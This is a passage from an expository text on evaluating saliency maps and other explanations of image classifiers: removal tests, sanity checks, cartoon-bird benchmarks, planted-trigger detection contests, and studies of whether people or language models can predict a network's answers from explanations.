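The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map follows the petals closely, removing its top pixels leaves a daisy-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to identify daisies by the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this effect is large enough to distort the scores of popular methods. Its alternative test, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy estimates of the missing pixels to make the outline harder to detect.

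Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a saliency map can score better on both tests without containing any more information about the network. They blurred finished maps without using the network or the picture again. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small.

They also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the network. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first pixel. The map marks the first pixel in half of all cases and the second in the other half, depending on the network. After the marked pixel is removed, a retrained network can read off the label half the time and must guess otherwise, so its accuracy is 75%. If the map instead always marks the first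 pixel, accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, although the map no longer depends on the network.

In real photographs, the bias seems to come from removing pixels in blobs. Song and colleagues erased half of each CUB picture at random. Retrained networks got 71% right when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, while a rectangle may hide the bird's whole head.

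This casts some doubt on the 2018 results for the two best methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. They may have done better because their maps are more faithful, or just because the maps mark larger blobs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the same effect. Its own maps did slightly worse than Grad-CAM's on ROAR until they were smoothed, and then did equally well. Random blobs about as large as those in the map would be a better control than scattered random pixels.

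### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down, and continued layer by layer until the whole network was random. At each step they compared the new map with the original, for example by the rank correlation between their pixel values, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

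By the end of this test, the network retains nothing it learned, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same throughout.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the measure included the signs of the scores. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the correlation between absolute values remained high. The correlation between signed values fell to zero almost at once. Suppose three regions score +5, +3 and +1 before randomisation and −5, +3 and −1 afterwards. Their absolute values are identical, but the region that counted most in favour of the class now counts most against it. A map that shows only bright and dark areas would hide this change. The outline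 survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the shape of the input shows through whatever the gradients are.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. Guided Backprop still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class. The maps that failed the checks looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no network. People may find these maps convincing simply because objects have edges.

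Two replies complicate these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the pictures. A typical photograph has one main object, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, Guided Backprop marked the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients. A method's failure therefore applies only to the kind of picture tested, and testers should run the check on their own pictures and network. The check takes little computation because randomising weights requires no training.

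*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that maps from methods which leave the gradients unmodified do change when the network's weights are randomised, but it suggests that the change may come mostly from noise. A randomised network may be less smooth, which makes its gradients noisier.

Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that a map matches what the network computes. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would also pass. Plain gradients passed but did worse than random pixels on ROAR, because a map can depend on the weights and still rank the pixels badly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the check on HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable, and found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. This shows only that the maps change when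 the weights do, though the paper takes it to mean that the marked regions are what the model really sees.

### Birds with removable parts

Many of these problems arise because nobody knows the right map for a real photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a collection of pictures for which they could estimate the right map. The pictures show cartoon birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can redraw any picture without a part such as the beak, leaving no hole. Half of the training pictures had random parts missing, so a bird without a beak was not an unusual input for the network.

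To test faithfulness, the tester removes one part of the bird at a time and records how far the score for the right species falls. The tester also adds up the saliency map's values within each part and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the score drops. For example, if the score drops rank the parts as beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the map's ranking differs only in putting wings before beak, the correlation is 0.9. Hesse and colleagues rescale the average correlation so that 0.5 means no relation, which makes weak results look better than they are. The table shows their scores converted back into correlations for four methods on two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

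| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Even the best of these correlations is modest, and on ResNet-50 all four methods are close to useless for ranking the parts. The methods do much better at the easier task of finding which parts matter at all. For example, when Hesse and colleagues kept only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important, the networks gave the same answer 86% to 94% of the time.

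The researchers acknowledge that the test assumes each part contributes separately. If a network can recognise a species from either the beak or the tail, removing one changes little, so the test rates both as unimportant. A method that works on cartoon birds may also fail on photographs, where parts overlap and backgrounds carry information.

Researchers can also use the same pictures to test explanations other than saliency maps. Hesse and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, a prototype classifier, on the birds and examined 1,000 of its matches between a region of a test picture and a stored prototype. Only 510 of the pairs had a bird part in common, so a viewer who assumes that a match shows the same part, such as a beak, in both pictures would often be wrong. About a quarter of the test regions contained no part of the bird.

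### Whether the rankings carry over to vision transformers

The rankings don't carry over reliably from one network to another. In the table above, Grad-CAM comes first on VGG16, third on ResNet-50 and second on the transformer, though the order on ResNet-50 means little because repeated runs of the test can differ by about as much as the gaps between the methods. Hesse and colleagues also average this score with two others, which measure how well a map finds all the relevant parts and whether it distinguishes between classes. On this average, Grad-CAM drops from 0.86 on VGG16 to 0.66 on the transformer, while Integrated Gradients stays between 0.81 and 0.85. Chefer LRP, a method developed for transformers, has the best average on the transformer, 0.86. On the correlation test alone, RISE does better than Chefer LRP, with 0.58 against 0.48.

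The tests also disagree with each other. Integrated Gradients has the best average on FunnyBirds among the methods that work with any network, yet it did worse than randomly chosen pixels on ROAR. The two studies use different pictures and networks, and they also test different things, since ROAR trains new networks and FunnyBirds keeps the original.

More recent results often come from papers that propose their own method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on three ImageNet classifiers because deletion and insertion can leak information through the shape of the removed region. Its own method gets the best overall ROAD score on all three. The paper also treats the maps' strong overlap with object outlines as evidence of faithfulness. But this overlap isn't evidence of faithfulness if a network relies on the background. Smoother maps also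 tend to get better ROAD scores, whether or not they contain more information.

Published rankings are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for explaining a particular transformer. It is safer to run two or three of these tests on that network, with random controls, and to drop any method that doesn't outperform the controls.

### Planted triggers

Another way to know the right explanation is to build a flaw into the network on purpose. An experimenter can train a network to give a particular wrong answer in response to a particular cue, the trigger. Such a hidden flaw is called a trojan or backdoor.

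*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoor triggers to test saliency maps. The tester adds the trigger to a picture, computes the map for the wrong answer it causes, and replaces the marked pixels with those of the clean original. If the map marks the trigger, the wrong answer should disappear. Filling in the original pixels leaves no hole that could reveal the class. The tester has to limit how many pixels a map may mark, since a map that marked everything would restore the whole picture and pass.

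It's harder to find a trigger when nobody shows you a picture that contains it. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest of this kind. It built on a 2023 benchmark by Casper and others for tools that generate pictures of whatever drives a network towards a given class. They had planted 12 trojans of three types in an ImageNet network:

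| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | A jaguar pattern makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs in the picture | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

For each trojan, a tool had to produce pictures or captions that hinted at the trigger. A hundred crowdworkers used these to try to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method in the 2023 study, they were right 49% of the time, or about 42% after correction for guessing.

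Yun and colleagues beat this record with one of the four entries featured in the 2024 competition. They trained an image generator to produce patches that push the network towards the wrong class. Across the two studies, various methods helped people find all the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that tools can't yet interpret style triggers, or that crowdworkers can't recognise a style from the tools' results.

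The competition also included four secret trojans, which entrants could try to identify by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked in only 18% to 40% of cases. Two of the five teams identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. One of the perfect entries was again by Yun and colleagues. The other was TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, which translates words into patterns of activity inside the network and measures how strongly each word pushes the network towards a class.

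This is impressive, since the teams had no list of options to choose from. But both winning methods compare the flawed network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, searches for concepts that affect the flawed network but not an ordinary ImageNet network. Someone looking for a natural flaw usually has no clean version to compare with. Any other network trained on the same daisy photographs may also rely on lawns, in which case comparing the two would not reveal the flaw.

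The entrants also knew that there were triggers to find, and apparently which wrong answer each trigger produced. A botanist who uses a daisy classifier doesn't know whether it has a flaw or which class a flaw would affect. If she already suspects that it relies on the lawn, she can test that directly with edited photographs and hardly needs a tool. Tools would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, and a multiple-choice question that includes the right answer doesn't measure how well they do this. The test also includes no networks without triggers, so it can't show how often people would report a trigger that isn't there.

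Casper and colleagues call trojans a basic sanity check and acknowledge that not all real bugs resemble them. This seems right. A tool that can't reveal a planted trigger such as a fork probably won't reveal anything subtler, so failing the test is strong evidence against the tool. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because an experimenter plants one distinct cue that leads to one wrong answer, while a natural flaw may consist of many weak cues that usually lead to the right answer.

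A more realistic test would mix flawed and clean networks, not tell the testers which are which, and ask them to describe any problem in their own words. In ordinary use, a tool's output is best treated as a hypothesis to test on edited photographs.

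## Testing whether people can predict the network from an explanation

A saliency map can be faithful to a network without helping people understand how the network behaves. To test whether it helps, experimenters let people study explanations of some of the network's answers and then ask them to predict its answers to new pictures. In the daisy test, participants could look at the page of explanation while they answered, because it contained a general rule. A saliency map could reveal the network's answer for its picture, so it can't be shown during the test, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

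### Running the study

Suppose a tester wants to know whether saliency maps help people predict when a network answers "daisy". She could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on many photographs and pick equal numbers of daisies that it recognises, daisies that it misses, other things that it labels "daisy" and other things that it doesn't.
2. Assign each participant at random to one of three groups.
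3. Show every participant five photographs with the network's answers. The first group also sees the saliency maps, the second sees no maps, and the third sees maps that have nothing to do with the network.
4. Show seven new photographs without answers or maps, and ask what the network answered.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice with fresh photographs, then compare the groups' scores.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) uses this design and reports these numbers. The learning phase leaves out the correct labels because they aren't needed there and could bias people. Each person belongs to only one group, since people who predicted first without maps and then with them might improve through practice alone. The third group is a control, because any coloured map may make people look harder at the pictures. Its maps mark whatever stands out to the eye and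 are computed without using the network.

As in the daisy test, the mix of photographs in step 1 limits people who simply name the flower to 50%. But a group can score above 50% and still be mostly naming the flower. For example, it might predict 95% of the network's correct answers but only 25% of its mistakes, for an average of 60%. A group that scores 60% on both kinds of picture has the same average but has learned something different, so the tester should report the two scores separately.

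Online participants also need screening. Colin and colleagues began with a practice round on pictures of cats and a quiz on the instructions, which asked, for example, whether the AI is always right. During the test they included pictures whose answers were still on the screen, and they excluded anyone who got one of these wrong. The final analysis covered 723 of the 1,150 participants. The results therefore describe attentive people who can already read a heat map in an easy case. Testing one method on one task cost about $50.

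### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran the study on three pairs of classes. The first was huskies and wolves, for which they had trained a network on biased pictures so that it relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. The second was leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third was kit fox and red fox, two ImageNet classes that a standard ResNet50 often confuses. The researchers balanced the networks' right and wrong answers for the huskies and the foxes but not for the leaves, because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

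The table gives the share of the network's answers that each group predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the group without maps.

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
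| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised the score by just over 20 points. Its coarse heat maps presumably made it easy to see that the network was using the snow. For the leaves, where the network seems to use veins and edges, the finer maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best, though the differences between methods are small.

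No method helped with the foxes. Each group had 30 people, who made 21 predictions each. The usual formula puts the margin of error for a difference between two groups at about 5 points either way, but the real margin is wider because each person answered repeatedly. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit. However, with four of the six methods, people scored at least 3 points lower than the group without maps, so a large benefit seems unlikely.

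### Why the maps didn't help with the foxes

Colin and colleagues tested whether the fox maps failed to help because they were less faithful. They compared each method's benefit with its deletion score and found no pattern that could explain the failure. If anything, on the other two tasks, the methods with the best deletion scores tended to help people least. Two other measures, including insertion, predicted the benefit no better.

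This means that a good deletion score can't replace a study with people. The comparison doesn't rule out that faithfulness matters to users, since it covers only six methods per task and deletion is an unreliable measure of faithfulness. An experimenter could test the link between faithfulness and usefulness more directly by setting the quality of the explanations in advance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with time-series plots. Different groups learn from heat maps that overlap 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that separates the two classes. The same design would work for images in which the experimenter has planted the cue.

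Colin and colleagues prefer another explanation for the foxes. A saliency map shows which part of the image the network relied on, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. But in the husky pictures, anyone can see that the marked region is snow.

To test this idea, the researchers cut out the regions that each method marked and used a standard program to estimate how similar they look across the two classes. The similarity scores were between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes and no higher than 0.31 for the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. Their results for the leaves don't fit this very well, because Integrated Gradients scored 0.41 there, as high as any method on the foxes,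 and still helped people significantly. The distinction between "where" and "what" is plausible, but this measurement offers only modest support for it.

If the problem is missing information about "what", concept-based explanations should do better. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, reran the study with 465 people and three concept-based methods. Their own method, also called VisionLogic, picks out the few internal features that are enough to produce the network's answer. It then blurs parts of each picture to find which region activates each feature, and viewers look for what these regions share across pictures. The other two, ACE and CRAFT, also extract recurring visual patterns.

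On images of huskies and wolves, people who learned from VisionLogic's explanations correctly predicted 85% of the network's answers, compared with 68% for people without explanations. ACE and CRAFT gave no clear benefit. On images of foxes, none of the three methods helped. People without explanations scored 86%, and people with VisionLogic scored 84%.

So explanations that come closer to showing "what" didn't help with the fox pair either. But 86% is far above the 60% that Colin and colleagues found for the same two classes, so the network's answers must have been much easier to predict, perhaps because it was right about more of the pictures. That left little room for an explanation to help. Scores near 100% also bunch together, so Geng and colleagues used statistical tests based on the order of the scores, which don't assume a bell curve.

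### Explanations of wrong answers

A botanist who works with a classifier may care less about predicting its answers than about noticing when they are wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this with 950 people in 19 studies of 50. They covered four kinds of explanation:

- Grad-CAM heat maps
- heat maps from BagNet, a classifier that is interpretable by design and adds up evidence from small patches
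- matches between parts of the picture and stored prototypes, from ProtoPNet
- matches from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree

In the agreement task, participants saw a picture and the explanation for one answer, and said how confident they were that the answer was correct. They didn't see any class names. Each person judged five correct and five wrong answers in random order. The table shows how often they accepted each kind.

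| Pictures and explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% |
| CUB, BagNet | 76% | 58% |
| CUB, ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 71% | 55% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66% | 64% |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers in every study. Even ProtoPNet, which did best, lowered acceptance by only about 20 points when the answer was wrong. Adding three example pictures of the predicted class to the heat maps improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points, but participants still tended to accept wrong answers.

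Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the answer is wrong. The table clearly shows that these explanations are poor at revealing errors. It is less certain that they cause the trust, because no group judged the answers without explanations. The researchers left this group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the answers. They might still have accepted 60% of the answers because they expect software to be right most of the time, in which case the explanations would have added no trust.

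The distinction task makes it harder for participants to accept the network's prediction by default. They see four explanations of the same picture, each for a different class, and must choose the one for the correct class, so random guessing scores 25%. When the network was right about a CUB picture, people chose correctly 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, they scored only 26% with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet, which suggests that these explanations are of little use for catching the network's mistakes.

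For the two heat map methods, participants also had to say which of the four classes the network had predicted. This is closer to a test of simulatability, although the explanations stayed on the screen. BagNet's heat maps are faithful to the network's last step, in which it predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants could in principle work out the prediction by comparing the four maps, which shared one colour scale. Yet on CUB they identified it only 50% of the time when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong.

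The prototype classifiers had a different problem. People chose the class whose prototypes looked most similar to the picture, which is also how the classifiers decide, but they judged similarity differently. Their similarity judgements had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's. Decision trees themselves did not confuse the participants, who got 86.5% right on a simple example. The difference in similarity judgements fits the FunnyBirds result that only about half of ProtoPNet's matches had a bird part in common.

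*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* doesn't show prototypes as the classifiers use them. It hides the similarity scores, sorts the prototypes by class and has participants rate vague qualities on a fine scale. Colin and colleagues also consider it unfair to simplify some explanations and not others. These objections limit what the study shows about the original explanations, but they aren't evidence that the originals work better. Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree because its 511 decision nodes had overwhelmed people in a pilot study, and participants had to make only the last two decisions. The full version would probably have been harder to follow.

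*ProDG* (2026), which generates artificial prototypes, found a similar contrast between easy and hard classes. It asked people which of several explanations best matched a picture. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet and worse on CUB, where the species look alike. This is only indirect evidence about simulatability, because people matched explanations to pictures rather than predicting the network's answers.

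Asking people whether they understand the network can't replace any of these tasks. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding after the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". The average dropped to 3.5 after they saw their scores. One participant wrote, "I was surprised that my score was not very much higher than random guessing".

### Predicting a single unit

The tests described so far ask people to predict the network's final answer. To test an explanation of a single unit, the experimenter needs a different question, such as which of two pictures makes the unit respond more strongly. Random guessing then scores 50%, and participants can't rely on naming the object.

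Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this task to test feature visualisations. A participant sees two sets of reference pictures for a unit, up to nine that excite it strongly and nine that excite it least. Two new photographs then appear between the sets, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant tries to pick the one that excites the unit more. The reference pictures are feature visualisations in one condition and ordinary ImageNet photographs in the other.

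People did better with the photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, than with feature visualisations. In the first experiment, 10 people answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with visualisations and close to 50% without any reference pictures. After correction for guessing, photographs gave 84% of a perfect score and visualisations 64%. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where 23 people answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with visualisations.

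| Reference pictures (second experiment) | Feature visualisations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One that excites the unit most | 64% | 73% |
| Nine of each kind | 72% | 91% |

Experts in neural networks did no better than laypeople, so experimenters can probably recruit participants online. Results were similar for randomly chosen units and units that earlier researchers had singled out as especially easy to interpret. Because every unit gets a score on the same scale, researchers can also use the task to compare whole networks.

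The comparison may favour photographs, because the test pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units behave on natural pictures, and that supporters of feature visualisation claim it shows more precisely what a unit responds to. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't settle which method better reveals the exact feature that drives the unit.

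The bigger limitation is the choice of test pictures. Suppose a unit responds to white petals, and the photographs that activate it most all show daisies on lawns. If one test picture shows a lorry and the other shows another daisy on a lawn, a participant can pick the right one without knowing whether the unit responds to the petals, the yellow centre or the grass. Borowski and colleagues deliberately used extreme pictures to measure the best performance people could reach, and they warn that less extreme pictures may give different results. A harder test would pair a daisy on gravel with a lawn without daisies, or use two pictures that activate the unit to a similar degree.

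Researchers can also ask people to predict how strong a response will be, not just to choose between two pictures. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) did this for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first network's activity into parts that are supposed to be easier to name. Participants looked at five pictures that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. They then marked the expected response as low, medium or high in each of 16 regions of ten pictures, half of which were random. Two features took people 25 minutes on average, so covering a network with thousands of features this way would take a great deal of participants' time.

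The study began with 21 participants and dropped those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This is a reasonable way to remove people who didn't try, but it can also remove people who looked carefully and couldn't name the feature. Their answers are evidence that the feature is hard to interpret, so dropping them makes it look clearer than it is. A tester should count such answers as failures unless the person also fails a separate attention check.

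### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow, so some researchers have replaced the participants with large language models. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this for text classifiers in *ConSim*. Their language model, the simulator, first reads a description of the task and sometimes a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then reads example texts with the classifier's answers and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. It then predicts the classifier's answers to new texts without explanations. *ConSim* ran 24,560 combinations of classifier, text collection, explanation method and other settings on one simulator for about $7, less than the $50 that Colin and colleagues needed to test one method on one task with people.

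The simulators ranked the explanation methods fairly consistently. But a language model has already learned a lot about the tasks. If the classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, a language model can label a review without using the explanation.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs that this happens. They gave simulators the task description and the class names, but no examples or explanations. On several text collections, the simulators still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a simulator has to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70%. Apparently, the same texts often mislead both simulators and classifiers.

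Adding explanations changed scores little. They rose slightly with three of the four simulators and fell with the fourth. In one case, the simulator had to predict whether a classifier labelled a biography "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon". One method explained "dentist" with words like "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed unhelpful words like "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist". The simulator's average score was 71% with both methods. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier mostly made its predictions worse.

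The basic control, as with people, is to run the same test without the explanations. A second control would replace the explanations with those of a different classifier. If the simulator's predictions stay the same, it isn't using the content of the explanations.

*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to work out from the examples what each label means. But an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing which class is which. To demonstrate this, the 2026 paper invented an empty explanation that names the predicted class as its only "concept", for example "surgeon" for a biography that the classifier labelled "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method. A study with hidden class names should therefore include one like it as a third control, because a method that can't beat it may only be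 revealing the labels.

Both papers study text, and the simulators in the second had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task directly. A simulator that accepts pictures could do the same, since it can recognise a daisy without an explanation. Until someone compares simulators with people on the same image explanations, simulator scores are most useful for choosing which explanations to test on people.

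In human studies, using equal numbers of the network's right and wrong answers lowers the scores of participants who always name the flower correctly, but not of those who make the same mistakes as the network. If a participant and the network both mistake a white butterfly on a yellow flower for a daisy, the participant can predict the network's error without knowing anything about how it works. Measuring how often this happens requires a control group that sees no explanations.

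### What a pass shows

If people who studied the maps clearly outperform people who didn't on a balanced set of new pictures, with the maps hidden, then the maps taught them something about the network that the example answers alone did not. However, people can score high with little help from the explanations. When Geng and colleagues asked people whether a network would answer "otter" or "beaver", those who had studied VisionLogic's explanations got 98% right, and those without explanations got 89%.

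Individual scores can vary widely even when the average is good. In *HIVE*, participants averaged 71% with Grad-CAM on correctly classified birds, with a standard deviation of 33 points between participants. Many must have been close to perfect, while others were probably guessing. If every botanist on a survey has to catch the network's errors, the share of people who reach the pass mark matters more than the average.

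The result is also limited because Colin et al. and Geng et al. asked people to choose between only two classes. An ImageNet network can output 998 others, and someone who has learned when it labels an image "kit fox" rather than "red fox" may still be unable to predict when it will label one "coyote".

Rare failures are the hardest to cover. If the network labels every photograph with a certain watermark "daisy", and one photograph in 500 has the watermark, then about two in three random test sets of 200 pictures will contain no such photograph. Even if people predict all 200 answers correctly, the usual 95% confidence limit on their error rate is still about 1.5%, or 15,000 pictures in a million. Including more of the network's mistakes helps only with the kinds the tester has already found, so she also has to search for unusual cases, for example with the tools for finding planted triggers.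 These cases need their own score, because adding ten watermarked photographs to 200 ordinary ones would change the average by less than 5 percentage points even if people got all ten wrong.

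## Setting accuracy targets for a classifier built from understandable parts

The tests described so far check an explanation of a finished network. Another approach is to build a classifier from parts that people can understand and measure its accuracy. If a program that looks for white petals around a yellow disc recognises daisies about as well as an ordinary network does, its builder seems to know what it takes to recognise a daisy. A target such as "90% on five ImageNet classes" is also easy to check. But reaching it shows understanding only if the parts do what their names suggest, and the classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they do.

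### The constructability prototype

Segerie and Gédéon, of the French organisation Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed this approach under the name "constructability" in a 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum. Developers would use language models to write a system as ordinary code instead of training one large network. The models would write the code in small changes that people and programs can review. Small networks with narrow tasks would handle the parts that are too hard to code. The larger aim is to build AI systems that people can audit before use. Image recognition is a hard test of the approach because nobody has managed to write good rules for ImageNet by hand.

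Their prototype recognises one ImageNet class, which consists mostly of daisies. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model draws up a graph of visual features and revises it for each training picture. In a trial on another class, Claude linked construction company information and safety warnings to "signs posted", and that in turn to "temporary fence". The graph for the daisies is simpler: a flower head (made up of petals and a disc), a leaf and a stem.
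2. A segmentation program cuts the training pictures into pieces, and someone sorts the pieces into petals, discs, leaves and stems. Segerie and Gédéon wanted a language model to do the sorting, but it was too unreliable, so they did it by hand.
3. A small network learns to recognise each kind of piece, such as petals, from pieces shown alone on a black background.
4. A layer with 25 parameters combines the petal and disc networks into a flower head detector. Another 25 parameters combine flower head, leaf and stem into the final answer.
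5. Reviewers look at what each part responds to and correct mistakes. In one picture, the petal detector worked but the disc detector was wrong, which called for another round of changes.

| Detector | Parameters of its own | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole class, on a balanced set | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network, for comparison | 1,000 | 92% |

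The whole classifier scores lower than any of the parts listed. The parts were presumably tested on different, easier pictures, since otherwise the builders could have used the flower head detector alone and scored 85%.

An early reader of the post asked whether its size comparison contained a typo. The version they quoted gave each part fewer than 1,000 neurons and the ordinary network 1,000 parameters, which would make the ordinary network much smaller. The post now gives a limit of 1,000 parameters, but for each part separately. If the petal and disc networks are about as large as those for leaf and stem, the whole classifier has roughly 4 × 960 + 50 = 3,890 parameters. An ordinary network of that size might do better than 92%, so a fair comparison could show a gap larger than the current 16 points between 76% and 92%.

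Segerie and Gédéon proposed a broader test in a Manifund funding application, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*. They planned to spend one or two months automating the process and trying it on about five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They also wanted to replace the combining layers with plain code. The application sets no accuracy target for the five classes. Manifund lists the project as "Not funded", with $0 raised.

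Whether this could work at scale depends on whether a modular system can match a network in which everything connects to everything else, which Segerie and Gédéon call the central crux. They give two arguments that it can, but neither is very strong. The first is Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020 and gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But chess has exact rules and a board that a program can read without error, whereas most of the difficulty in classifying a flower from a photograph is finding the petals. The second is an estimate that a person who learned one new concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, which at 10 lines each would take 100 million lines of code, about as many as macOS contains. That much code would be hard to audit, even if each line were clear. One commenter on the funding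 page liked the general direction but thought failure the most likely outcome, and doubted that plain code alone would be practical for the kinds of AI that cause the most concern.

### How good 76% is

On a balanced set, guessing scores 50%, so the prototype's chance-corrected recovery is

(76 − 50) / (92 − 50) = 26 / 42 = 62%

With the earlier figure of 79%, recovery would be 69%, but this difference may mean little. If the test used 100 pictures, the margin of error around 76% would be about 8 points either way, so recovery could plausibly be between 42% and 82%, even if the 92% were exact. Recovery also depends on the choice of reference network. Against a larger network that scored 98% on the same pictures, it would be 26 / 48 = 54%.

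The prototype, built only from named parts, achieves 62% of the ordinary network's advantage over guessing. Unlike the same figure for an explanation, this recovery figure doesn't measure how much of the network the prototype explains, because nobody derived the prototype from that network and the two may rely on different cues.

A balanced test also makes both classifiers look more useful than they would be on a collection in which daisies are rare. Suppose a botanist searches a million photographs, 1,000 of which show a daisy, using a classifier that is 76% accurate both on daisies and on everything else. It finds 760 of the daisies, but it also labels 24% of the other 999,000 photographs, or 239,760, as daisies. Only 760 of its 240,520 "daisy" labels, or 0.3%, are correct.

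| Accuracy on daisies and on other pictures | Daisies found | False alarms | Share of "daisy" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 760 | 239,760 | 0.3% |
| 92% | 920 | 79,920 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |

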